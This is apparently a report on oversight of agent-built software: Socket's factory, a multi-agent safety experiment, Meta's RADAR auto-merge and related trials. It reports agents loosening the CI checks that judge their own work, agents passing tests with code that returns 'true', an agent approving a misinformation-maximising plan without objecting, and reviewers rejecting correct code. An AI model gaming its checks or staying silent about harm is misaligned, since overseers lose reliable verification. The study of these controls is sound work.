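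Both factories kept human approval throughout, so there is no evidence of what would have happened without it, and we can't conclude that Socket can drop the step. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that faced the same shortage of human attention and made human review optional, reasoning that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Agents wrote all of the product's code, and about 1,500 pull requests were merged in five months. Optional review is easier to defend for that product, which has several hundred internal users and some outside testers, than for a security tool that customers install on their own machines.

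### How a factory changes its own score

An ordinary test of a coding agent fixes the tasks and the scoring method in advance. A factory's agents can alter both, which Jiang and Lysenko call endogenous feedback. They describe the factory's state with three variables: the product P, the backlog of issues B, and the validation process E, which includes the tests. Measured progress is E(P, B), the result of applying the validation process to the product and the backlog. Agents can raise this measure by improving P, as intended, but also by changing B or E, or by merging changes before anyone knows whether P has improved.

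Agents filed almost all of the issues in Socket's backlog. If they filed 95% of the 704 issues, people filed about 35, so even if the factory fixed all of those, more than 90% of its 450 fixes dealt with problems that agents had reported. Many of these may have been worth fixing, and finding a bug before a customer does is useful. But an agent with a standing order to find bugs will keep finding something, and a plain count of fixes makes no distinction between a clumsy error message and an installation that fails. At another factory, described in *We built a software factory in 10 days. Here's what we learned* (Malguitou and Bichard, 2026), an agent could refill an empty backlog by reading the factory's written assessment of its own product and opening issues for anything below standard. About 87% of the merged work there involved no person.

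Agents at Socket also wrote 40 of the 58 pull requests that changed the CI workflows, the files that determine which checks run and when. Jiang and Lysenko had two language models classify the effects of the agents' changes. Seven of the changes loosened the checks. The two models agreed closely (a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but they could both make the same mistake.

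Loosening a check is sometimes right, for instance when a test fails at random. Changes that help one goal but harm another are harder to judge. Agents made CI faster by moving end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole program as a user would, to a nightly run. That is a success for an agent whose job is to improve CI, but it also meant that some breakage would show up only after the change that caused it had merged. Jiang and Lysenko found no sign that agents were gaming the checks on purpose, and they didn't test whether the CI changes led to any of the escapes.

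In Barnes and colleagues' terms, these files belong to the control plane. People kept formal authority over it, since they reviewed the CI changes and the maintainer personally made all 16 changes to the agents' instructions. But the person who approved 502 pull requests without requesting a change probably also approved most of the CI changes, so control over the rules may be no stronger than control over the code.

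Elsewhere, review of agents' CI changes is sometimes weaker still. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) found that CI files made up only 3.25% of agents' changes in public repositories. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) studied pull requests from mid-2025 in popular repositories. Of the agents' pull requests that changed both the application and its CI or other deployment files, between 43.1% and 56.2% merged without outside review, in a median of under 31 minutes. The paper calls the danger circular verification, because a change can pass checks that it has itself rewritten.

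Timing also inflates the score, because a merge counts on the day it happens and any fault appears later. Jiang and Lysenko would wait for a fixed period, such as two weeks, before counting a fix.

### From 450 fixes to 418

They show the size of the correction with their own figures. The factory closed 450 issues as fixed. Two releases delivered 425 of those fixes to users, and the other 25 had not yet reached them. Seven of the delivered fixes had a fault that was known when they shipped or found afterwards, which leaves 418, or 93% of the 450. The 14 escapes that the factory corrected before release don't reduce the total further.

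The 418 is a maximum, because nobody knows how many faults went undetected. If the searches found only half of the escapes, they missed another 25. If those shipped at the same rate as the ones found, about 24 of them shipped, which would reduce the total to 394.

The count of 418 also includes trivial and important repairs without weighting them differently. Jiang and Lysenko propose a weighting scheme, which was not in place during the study. The maintainer would give each issue a severity from a scale fixed in advance, so that agents can't inflate the value of their own reports. Each goal, such as correctness or CI speed, would have a separate total, and the agents' CI changes would count only towards the CI goal. The manager agent would then try to raise these totals within limits on money, human time and the escape rate.

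### The planned test with hidden checks

The remedy for agents editing their own tests is to judge them by tests they can neither edit nor see. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, explains why the company StrongDM did this. Its early agents sometimes passed a narrow test by writing code that just returned "true", and an agent can rewrite a test stored with the code to match that code. So the team began to check its software against scenarios of real use, often kept outside the codebase.

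*SpecBench* (2026) also supports the idea experimentally. It gave agents 30 programming tasks with visible tests for each feature, then ran hidden tests that combined those features as a real user might. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was wider for smaller models.

Jiang and Lysenko plan to try hidden tests on the command-line tool as their central experiment of the next five months. They will randomly assign pull requests to the standard checks or to a gate with hidden tests. The hidden tests will run before the merge and outside the CI files that agents can change. For 14 days after each merge, agents that don't know which gate a change went through will look for faults in it. Jiang and Lysenko predict that fewer faults will escape with hidden tests, and they will decide in advance how much slowdown they would accept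 in return. Random assignment should remove the selection effect that affects most figures on review.

Escapes are rare, so the experiment has to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the escape rate from 5.6% to 2.8%, it needs more than 800 fixes in each group, with roughly 45 escapes in one and 22 in the other. Jiang and Lysenko expect this to take about three months at the pace the factory had reached by the end of the study. That implies about 18 fixes a day, below the average of 30 over the 15 days, so the early burst of repairs had already slowed.

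Two weaknesses will remain even if the test goes to plan. Agents will look for the faults, so any kind they can't recognise will go uncounted in both groups. Each rejection also gives the coding agents a hint about the hidden tests, so over months they may learn what the tests contain. The experiment keeps human approval for both groups, and it won't measure how many faults the reviewer catches.

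## An experiment on responsibility in teams of agents

Socket never gave its factory's work to a single agent for comparison. In a controlled experiment reported in *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to one agent and to a team running on the same model, and the team usually produced the less safe result. The researchers attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, a term from social psychology for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it.

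### Tasks with conflicting goals

In the main task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers tested the finished program on 100 more, 28 of them from patients with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

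No program could meet both goals. Catching 95% of the sepsis cases means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to $1,445 even without false alarms. The budget covers treatment for only 14 patients, half the number who have sepsis. The agents knew both goals and had to decide how much of one to give up for the other. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught, so a less safe program sent more sick patients home. The score measures caution more than quality, since a program that treated everyone would get 100%.

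In the team version, a project-manager agent split the work into eight modules and gave each to a coding agent. The coders shared a folder but couldn't message each other. The single agent did everything itself.

The second software task was a news recommender that picked 50 articles from a set of 90, of which 45 were misinformation. The more popular articles were mostly misinformation, so a list with less misinformation got fewer views. The goals were at most 5% misinformation and at least five million views. No list of 50 articles could meet either goal, because only 45 articles were genuine and the 50 most popular had about 4.3 million views in total. The scores are still useful for comparing a team with a single agent.

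The researchers used five Anthropic models and ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times. Their main statistical analysis covers 1,054 runs of the sepsis task and 1,079 of the recommender. They also had teams of eleven or twelve agents write consulting proposals for ten scenarios, some of them plainly unethical, such as evading sanctions. Another model graded the ethics of each proposal from 1 to 7.

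### The gap between a team and one agent

Single agents had higher average safety scores than teams with every model on both software tasks, but the size of the gap varied enormously.

| Model | Sepsis gap (percentage points) | Recommender gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

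With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agents' programs. But the same model had the smallest gap between teams and single agents on the recommender. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of a team on a different task.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar inconsistency in an earlier study of the same tasks, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. When they replaced Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, the sepsis gap fell from 15.4 points to 0.7, but the recommender gap stayed at 14.2. They found no general gap with two OpenAI models, though the single agent's ethics scores were already low with one of them, GPT-4.1. The newer study used only Anthropic's models and had funding from Anthropic's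 fellowship programme, so its numbers may not apply to other companies' models.

In the consulting tasks, Srinivasan and colleagues found a clear gap between teams and single agents with Opus 4.1 and a less consistent one with Opus 4.7. When the prompts stressed business results, Opus 4.7 teams scored 0.81 to 0.95 points lower than a single agent on the seven-point scale.

### Who checks the whole program

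To find out why the teams did worse, the researchers had Sonnet 4.6 read every agent's transcript. For the sepsis task, it recorded whether any agent had run the complete program on real data, seen it miss sepsis cases, and tried to fix the problem. It also noted when an agent saw the problem but left it to a colleague, argued that it didn't need fixing, or did nothing. Sonnet had to support every positive finding with a quotation from the transcript.

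Mythos Preview teams ran the complete program less often than single agents did, even though a team has nine agents that could run it. They also noticed harm less often, and were less likely to attempt a fix when they did notice. Across the five models, an agent noticed harm in about 27% of ordinary team runs on the sepsis task and 7% on the recommender.

In one recommender run described by Shen and colleagues, the agent writing the evaluation script came up with a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked the agent building the ranking engine to approve it. The second agent had designed a more balanced method and saw the problem, but it approved the plan without pointing out the conflict. Reviewing agents in these teams also tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own.

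Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assigned task is often sensible, because an agent that goes beyond its instructions can do harm too. But when every agent keeps to its own module, no agent takes responsibility for how the modules behave together.

The researchers then estimated how much of the sepsis gap these behaviours could explain. Across all five models, single agents' programs caught 24.1 percentage points more of sepsis cases than teams' programs did. The gap fell to 18.4 points when the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the whole program, to 16.8 when they added whether anyone had noticed harm, and to 3.9 when they added whether anyone had tried to fix it. Together, the three behaviours account for 84% of the gap.

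The 84% is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the fall comes from the last step, and trying to fix missed sepsis cases means trying to raise the safety score, so a strong link between the two is unsurprising. The model that labelled the transcripts also had each run's result, though it was told not to reason backwards from it. Random assignment shows that working in a team caused the gap, but the researchers only observed the testing and fixing, so they can't be sure that these behaviours caused the difference in scores. Diffusion of responsibility is still a good explanation for the sepsis result, but on the recommender the same behaviours explain just 16% of the gap, and even that could be due to chance.

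### What brought teams closer to a single agent

Review did not reliably close the gap. The researchers tried giving each coder its own reviewer, having the coders review each other, and having the manager review everything. In all three versions, a coder couldn't finish until the reviewer approved. Telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system still didn't make the results reliable. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't help either, nor did requiring coders to report concerns to the manager.

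Two other changes improved safety scores more. In one, the manager named a coder as safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the finished system and could edit any file. In the other, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work, and shared it with every coder. The table shows the gain in safety score over an ordinary team, across all five models.

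| Arrangement | Sepsis gain (percentage points) | Recommender gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |

On the sepsis task, adding a lead alone brought teams level with a single agent on average, though it helped less with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. Most of the lead's benefit came with more testing and fixing. The specification barely changed how often agents tested the program, but it seems to have made each coder more cautious within its own module, which may be why the lead and the specification worked best together. On the recommender task, the lead alone made almost no difference, and teams with both still scored about four points below a single agent. In the consulting tasks with Opus 4.1,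 adding an independent ethics lead alone raised teams above the single agent's score.

The effect of group chat varied widely by model. On the sepsis task, it raised the score by 54 points with Mythos Preview but lowered it by 3 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were split among them. Groups running a newer model, Mythos 5, chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. These results suggest that talking may not be enough, because an agent that notices a fault may fail to mention it or to persuade the others.

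Putting an agent in charge doesn't always help either. When Anthropic had large teams of agents build a computer game, the results were poor, and naming one agent as chief executive made little difference. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) found that a team leader and clearly stated priorities did improve performance among agents that shared a budget on behalf of different users. A leader probably helps most when it has a specific result to check and knows what should take priority.

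### When one agent writes, another reviews and a third releases

The teams in the sepsis experiment built parts of one program in parallel and never released anything. A pipeline passes a single change from agent to agent, so the sizes of these effects won't carry over, but the underlying weakness could.

Suppose the online shop's coding agent writes a fix for failed payments in yen. The reviewing agent confirms that the code matches the ticket, and the release agent confirms that the tests passed and that a review took place. Each agent has done its job, but none has tested a purchase in yen. Adding another reviewer might not help, since in the experiment even reviewers told to consider the whole system didn't reliably fix this problem.

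The shop could instead make the release agent responsible for whether payments work. The agent would make test purchases in every currency and stop the release if one failed. All three agents would also receive a short specification, such as "customers must pay exactly the price they see at checkout."

The safety lead in the experiment could edit any file. In a live pipeline, a release agent with that power could add unreviewed code. It would be safer if the agent could only block a release and send the change back, although the researchers didn't test a lead with such limited powers.

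### Whether the writer and the reviewer miss the same bugs

Having separate agents write and review code has two advantages. The reviewer, in a new session, doesn't see the conversation in which the writer settled on its approach, and its task is to find faults rather than finish the code. But if both agents run on the same model, they may lack the same knowledge, and each may rely on the other to catch mistakes. Agents on the same model can behave very similarly. When Anthropic started 30 of them at the same time on the game project, 18 gave their code branch the same name.

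Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured the overlap directly. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work in Korean (ten code modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. Song then compared reviews by the same model with reviews by models from other companies. Starting a new session brought little benefit by itself. The same model scored 28.6% there and 27.1% in the original conversation, a difference that could easily be chance. The score combines how many planted errors a reviewer finds with how many of its reports are correct.

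Using a second model helped more. Two separate reviews by Claude found 64 of the 150 errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 85. But this may only be because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces where the pairs could be compared, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, which is not a significant difference. On code alone, Claude in a new session had the highest combined score, at 40.7% compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4.

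Even the two different models tended to miss the same errors. In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their misses had been independent, about 54 of the 150 errors would have escaped both, but 65 did. Some of that overlap probably comes from errors that any reviewer would find hard to catch. These figures are rough because a program matched the reviewers' reports to the planted errors without a manual check, and Song could not verify the records of Claude's reviews against the model's original output. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more broadly that models often agree even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models agree more, so replacing both agents with better models may not make their errors more independent.

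A model may also judge its own code too favourably. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), a test on short Python exercises, Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time. Gemini and DeepSeek, judging the same pairs, also preferred Claude's solution, 63.4% and 64.2% of the time, so only 11 or 12 percentage points look like favouritism. Much of that difference came from a preference for code with written explanations, and the self-preference was no longer significant once the researchers standardised the style. DeepSeek preferred the other model's solution in every pairing.

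*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that models favour their own wrong answers mainly on tasks they do badly, and that reasoning at length before giving a verdict reduces this bias. If a coding agent and a reviewing agent run on the same model, the reviewer may therefore be least reliable on the changes that the coding agent is most likely to get wrong.

Reviewers can also be too strict. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which 12 current models reviewed correct and faulty modules written in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. All but one of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. The faults were all inside the module under review, so the test did not cover faults that appear only when the whole system runs. A reviewer that rejected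 59% of correct changes would cause long delays in a pipeline, and the coding agent might break working code while trying to satisfy it.

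## Meta's RADAR: merging low-risk changes without a human reviewer

One reviewer at Socket approved 502 pull requests without requesting a change. Meta no longer requires a human to approve a change when its software rates the change as unlikely to cause harm. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) describe this system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*. It had merged 331,720 changes by the time they wrote. They work for Meta and released no data on individual changes, so outsiders can't check their figures.

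### Why Meta stopped reviewing every change

Even in an article on speeding up code review, Meta (2022) insisted that "every diff must be reviewed, without exception". Agents have since made that rule much more work to follow. Adams and colleagues report that over one year, the amount of code in a typical change merged by a person grew by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer grew by 51%. They attribute more than 80% of the increase in the number of changes to agents. If both increases apply to the same developers, each now produces about 3.1 times as much code as a year earlier (2.059 × 1.51). The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

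Wang and Liu would slow the delegation of new work until reviewers caught up. Meta chose instead to reduce the number of changes that need a reviewer, which requires predicting which changes are safe.

### How Meta scores risk

Meta already had a risk classifier, the Diff Risk Score, which it had built for code freezes. During a freeze, such as over the holiday shopping season, some teams block all changes because an outage would cost too much. A risk score lets them block only the riskiest changes. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) judges such a model by how many serious incidents it would have caught by holding back a given share of changes. Holding back 10% of changes at random would catch about 10% of incidents, so a useful model has to do much better.

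Meta was then using logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, with inputs such as the size of the change. A language model trained on Meta's own past changes caught 1.05 to 1.52 times as many incidents, depending on how many changes it held back, according to slides by Abreu (2024). Meta has since adopted a model of this kind. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers trained it on past changes, each labelled 0 or 1 for risk. The model reads a new change's title, summary, test plan and code, then predicts the label. The risk score comes from the probability it gives each label.

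RADAR turns this score into a percentile, so a limit of P20 admits only the safest 20% of changes and P50 the safest half. Each organisation within Meta can choose its own limit. This would be impossible with a two-label classifier like the one at Vercel that Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) describe in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. But a percentile only ranks changes against each other. If changes in general become riskier, as they might when they double in size, the safest half becomes riskier too, unless Meta ranks new changes against a fixed set of old ones.

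Meta had tested the score to some extent before RADAR used it to replace reviewers. Meta reports that during a major partner event in 2024, its engineers merged more than 10,000 changes that a code freeze would have blocked, "with minimal production impact". This result is reassuring, but it lacks a comparison group.

Paraspatki and colleagues ran a randomised trial on more than 15,000 changes in the riskiest 5%. In one group, the system assigned an extra reviewer and warned authors who tried to merge without an expert's approval. Authors could dismiss the warning if they gave a reason. The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk limit rose by 9.56%, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45%. A second trial, on more than 5,000 risky changes, tested a better way of choosing the extra reviewer, and the reviewers chosen this way left 9.94% more comments. These trials show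 that the score can usefully direct human attention, but they don't show that people can safely ignore changes with low scores. The first trial's main result was also a lower risk score, which may not mean fewer incidents.

### One change from agent to merge

RACER, an agent at Meta, works from runbooks, which are reusable task templates that each contain the instructions and limits for one type of change. It merges about 3,000 changes a week. It can also create its own tasks from dashboards of code-quality problems. Suppose RACER is assigned to delete unused code and finds a function that converts old currency codes and appears to be unused. It deletes the function in an isolated environment, runs the build and the tests, and submits the change.

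RADAR first checks that the runbook behind the change has a good record, hasn't reached its daily cap and isn't on a list of banned templates. It then applies fixed rules that exclude any change to certain kinds of code. Next, it compares the change's Diff Risk Score with the limit for that runbook.

If the change qualifies, a language-model reviewer reads the code and sorts each part of the change into a category. The safe categories include deleting dead code, reformatting, editing comments, and adding logging or tests. Bugs, security holes, slower performance and large structural changes count as risk signals, as does complexity that would take a lot of effort to review. RADAR accepts the change only if every part is in a safe category, there are no risk signals, and the model rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. Adams and colleagues don't report how often changes with such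 ratings turn out to be faulty.

Automatic validation follows, though Adams and colleagues don't list its checks. The approved change then waits through a veto window of adjustable length. The paper doesn't give typical lengths or how many changes people have stopped this way, so it's hard to know whether the window works as a checkpoint or merely delays the merge. If nobody objects, the change merges and goes through Meta's usual release process, which typically includes a canary release. A change that fails at any stage goes to a human reviewer.

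Now suppose the function was in use. A year-end accounting job calls it by a name assembled from pieces of text, so a search of the code doesn't find the call. The runbook has a clean record, the change resembles thousands of harmless deletions, the language-model reviewer classifies the function as dead code, and no test runs the year-end job. A canary release in June wouldn't reveal the fault either. Most human reviewers would also miss it, but the engineer who wrote the job might catch it. RADAR's stages draw on several kinds of information (past incidents, the template's record, the code), so their errors are less likely to overlap than those of two similar reviewing agents, but none of these sources includes what that engineer knows.

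### Different limits for different sources

The limits depend heavily on who or what wrote the change.

| Source | Language-model review of each change | Record or approval needed | Daily cap | Risk limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic code transformation | No | One approval for the whole transformation | No | None |
| Code transformation that uses a language model | Yes | Review of its configuration | No | Safest 20% |
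| Agent task template (runbook) | Yes | Clean record over 60 days | 10 to 2,000 changes | Safest 50% if trusted, otherwise 20% |
| Human author | Yes | Suitable role and an on-call rota | No | Safest 5% by default |

A deterministic transformation follows fixed rules, such as replacing every call to an old function with a call to its replacement. The same input always gives the same output, so engineers can review the rules once and then accept every change the rules produce. They can't do this when a language model writes the changes, because its output may vary from one file to the next.

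The limits in the table are defaults or examples, and organisations can change them. One organisation, which Adams and colleagues call OrgA, has set its limit for automated changes so loosely that it "effectively" bypasses the Diff Risk Score and relies on the language-model reviewer. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the 50% and 20% limits as OrgA's own. They don't explain the discrepancy, so it is unclear how many of the automated changes the score filtered.

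RADAR can merge a trusted template's changes without a human reviewer if they fall in the safest half, but an engineer's changes must be in the safest 5%. The limit is looser for templates because each one does the same narrow job every time, so its past results are a good guide to its next change. An engineer's work varies more, from fixing a typo to rewriting the login system.

To qualify, a template must have caused no production incidents in the previous 60 days. It must also have low rates of reverts and of rejection by human reviewers, and enough merged changes to make its record meaningful. The number of changes matters because a template that has merged 300 without an incident could still have a true incident rate as high as 1%, which would mean 20 incidents a day at the top cap of 2,000 changes a day. Adams and colleagues don't give the minimum number of changes, but they say that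 the default cap is conservative and that only templates with an established record get a higher one. This is sensible because a low cap limits the damage while the record grows.

A template's record may also stop being a good guide when conditions change. About 59% of RACER's changes merge without human revisions, which suggests that people correct many of the rest. If reviewers fixed a template's mistakes before merging, its clean record partly reflects their corrections, and it may do worse without review. The limit on rejections reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a reviewer can ask for a correction without rejecting the change. Switching the underlying model could also make the old record misleading.

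### What RADAR won't merge

Changes to some code always go to a human reviewer, however safe they look. Such code includes open-source code, code that needs additional reviews, and code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on the accuracy of companies' financial reports. For changes written by people, RADAR also excludes drafts, changes that a reviewer has already rejected, changes during a code freeze, and changes that contain certain phrases or touch certain types of file.

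Meta permanently bans some templates from merging unreviewed work, either because they have caused incidents or because they work on sensitive areas. It also excludes any template with certain words in its name, including "test", so that agents can't alter the testing system without human oversight. At Socket, by contrast, agents wrote most of the changes to the checks that judged their own work. Excluding templates by name is a crude method, because one called "speed up slow checks" could weaken the tests just as easily, and Meta would have to rely on the other stages to catch it. People can also pause a template if it starts causing harm.

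### Deferred review for human authors

A change written by a person goes through two steps. In the first, Verification, RADAR checks the author, the kind of code, the CI results, the risk score and the language-model review. The author needs a suitable job, such as software engineer or data scientist, or more than ten merged changes in the past year. Software engineering interns must have worked at Meta for at least 60 days. The author's team must also have an on-call rota, so somebody is responsible if the change breaks something. A change that passes can merge immediately and be reviewed later.

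RADAR then tests the verified change against stricter criteria, which Adams and colleagues don't specify. If the change passes this second step, called Approval, no human has to review it. The change's author can still choose to wait for a human reviewer.

Deferred reviews could provide the most direct evidence on the value of human review, because people are reading changes that RADAR judged safe. Meta has a good case for waiving more reviews if the reviewers rarely find faults, but the first step is too lenient if they often do. Adams and colleagues don't report how many deferred reviews people completed or what the reviewers found.

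### What Meta reports

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, or 62%. At its peak, it reviewed 25,000 in a day. The changes it merged were reverted at one third the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate. Differences this large across so many changes are very unlikely to be due to chance.

Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR reduced the median time from submitting a change to closing it by "over 330%". This can't be literally true, because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. DX's *what are code reviews even for* interprets the figure as 3.3 times faster, or a reduction of about 70%, which is plausible but doesn't come from Adams and colleagues. They also report that the median time spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% shorter. Both figures compare RADAR's changes with changes that people reviewed, and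 simple changes probably took less time to review even before RADAR existed.

The paper also reports that Meta loosened a risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50% without making the system less safe. Its evidence is the same two ratios, one third and one fiftieth, calculated over all 535,290 changes. But that total combines changes from before and after the limit was loosened, so the ratios could still look excellent even if incidents had doubled afterwards. Supporting the claim would require separate rates for each period, and even those could reflect other changes that Meta made to RADAR at the same time.

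The pass rates are also hard to interpret. In the latest seven days, 26.31% of changes passed Verification, although the default limit for human authors admits only the safest 5%. Many organisations may use looser limits, or the percentage may leave out changes that earlier rules excluded.

### How much of the safety comes from selection

RADAR is supposed to accept only safe changes, so the changes it accepts should cause fewer incidents than others even if its review adds nothing. This selection effect can be large. In an example that Adams and colleagues use to explain the Diff Risk Score, a model flags the riskiest 10% of changes, which include 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% account for the remaining 40% of incidents, so their average risk is 0.40 ÷ 0.90 = 0.44 times the average for all changes, before any review.

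The gap is even larger when the unflagged changes are compared with the flagged ones, as they partly are in RADAR's case. The flagged 10% have 6 times the average risk, so sorting alone gives the unflagged changes less than one thirteenth of the flagged changes' incident rate.

The same arithmetic shows how well RADAR would have to sort changes for selection alone to explain Meta's results. Suppose RADAR handled the safest half of all changes. If that half contained 25% of all reverts, its revert rate would be one third of the rate for other changes, and a fairly ordinary classifier might achieve that. For the incident rate to be one fiftieth, the safest half would have to contain only 2% of all incidents. That is much harder, but RADAR doesn't sort by risk score alone. It also selects for changes that rarely break anything, such as reformatting and deleting dead code, and it excludes sensitive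 code altogether. Selection could therefore explain most or even all of both ratios.

RADAR's revert and incident rates are also calculated over all the changes it reviewed, including 203,570 that it didn't merge. Some of those may have merged later after a person reviewed them, but a change that never merged can't cause an incident, so including it lowers the rates. In the extreme case where none of them merged, and the rates for other changes cover only merged ones, RADAR's incident rate would rise from one fiftieth to about one thirty-first of the comparison rate, and its revert rate would be slightly over half the comparison rate.

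Faults may also take time to appear. At its peak rate, RADAR would review 535,290 changes in three weeks, so many of them may have been recent when Adams and colleagues counted the incidents. A fault in a job that runs only at year-end, for example, would not have shown up yet.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random, that their comparison is "not a causal estimate", and that some faults get repaired without anyone recording an incident. They also report that experts examined every incident by hand and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. Selection can't explain away that conclusion, but the footnote reporting it is clumsily worded, so this reading could be wrong.

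This is the right question because it concerns what the missing reviewer would have done. The answer is also a little more persuasive than it looks, since people who already know about a fault usually exaggerate how easy it was to see, and these experts reached the opposite conclusion. But the footnote omits how many incidents there were, how the experts decided, and whether they knew that RADAR had approved the changes. If there were only five incidents, the finding would be consistent with human reviewers catching as many as half of such faults. The finding also doesn't cover less serious faults or other benefits of review, such as helping engineers learn how the system works by reading each other's code. Adams and colleagues say that, according to a network analysis, the loss of this learning has been acceptable so far, but they don't present the analysis.

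The evidence suggests that Meta can identify a large group of changes that seldom cause incidents, and merging them without review hasn't led to a visible disaster. But it is still unknown how many more faults get through because nobody reads these changes, so the evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the headline ratios suggest.

### A comparison that would settle it

Meta could test whether human review reduces faults by randomly splitting changes that have passed every RADAR check into two groups. Half would merge as they do now, and the other half would first go to a human reviewer. Both groups would contain the same kinds of change, so any lasting difference in faults would come from the human review. Meta would have to count each change in its original group even if the reviewer rejected or rewrote it, because rejecting and rewriting changes is part of review. Paraspatki and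 colleagues' trials show that Meta can randomly assign different kinds of review on a large scale.

Incidents are so rare that the trial would have to be very large. If RADAR's changes caused two incidents per 100,000 and human review halved that, the trial would need about 2.4 million changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is roughly ten months of merges even at RADAR's peak rate. Engineers would have to read 2.4 million apparently harmless changes, which is the work Meta built RADAR to avoid.

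Reverts are more common, so comparing them would take less time. If 1.2% of unreviewed changes and 1.0% of reviewed ones were reverted, about 43,000 changes in each group would be enough to detect the difference. But a revert happens only when somebody notices a problem, and people may be less likely to notice faults in code that nobody has read. In a fairer trial, engineers would look for faults in random samples from both groups for a fixed period, without knowing which changes had been reviewed. Jiang and Lysenko plan a similar search at Socket, using agents instead of engineers.

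### GreenLight: a version for PyTorch

RADAR excludes open-source code, so it doesn't cover PyTorch, a machine-learning framework that Meta engineers help maintain. PyTorch (2026) announced a plan to build an open-source version of RADAR in its playbook for AI coding, published in May. By November the project had one, called GreenLight, which lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from PyTorch's own maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

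The May plan limited automatic approval to pull requests from maintainers who could already approve changes to the affected files. Pull requests from anyone else would still need a human reviewer. PyTorch said it wanted to remove delays for changes that were already easy to review, without lowering its standard for merging. At that time, approval also didn't merge a change automatically. *mergedog* (2026), a PyTorch developer's account of a tool that takes approved pull requests through CI, describes the tool as stopping once a person can type the merge command.

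GreenLight therefore seems to remove less human attention than RADAR does. When RACER writes a change and RADAR approves it, there may be no human reader. A PyTorch maintainer who uses an agent instead of writing code by hand is supposed to read every line, and in May the main codebase didn't accept unreviewed AI-generated code. If maintainers follow these rules, one human still reads each change, and automatic approval removes only the second reader. But the first rule depends on the maintainer's honesty and patience, and a maintainer with twenty agent-written changes to submit may not read every line.

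In October, PyTorch developer Edward Yang complained on the project's developer blog that Claude was too aggressive as a code reviewer and needed guidance on when to request changes. PyTorch can tolerate an automatic approver that is too strict, because the maintainer can still ask a colleague to review the change. Approving a harmful change would be worse, because the colleague might never see it.

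Limiting automatic approval to trusted maintainers also makes their accounts more valuable to an attacker. Someone who stole a maintainer's password, or misled an agent working under the maintainer's name, could submit a change that qualified for it. Previously, a second person would also have had to approve the change.

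## Vercel's trial of merging without human review

In April 2026, Phamous and colleagues reported that an agent was merging 58% of the pull requests to Vercel's largest monorepo (a single repository that holds several projects) without a human reviewer. The trial was much smaller than Meta's and covered only one codebase, but Vercel published enough counts for outsiders to check the arithmetic, while Meta left out most of the counts behind its ratios. Vercel sells a code-review agent, so it has an interest in the result.

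The repository contains Vercel's marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow, dashboards and internal tools. It receives over 400 pull requests a week, and until the trial every one needed a person's approval. The average change took 29 hours to merge once it was ready for review. Yet reviewers had approved over half of the changes without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes, according to the team's records.

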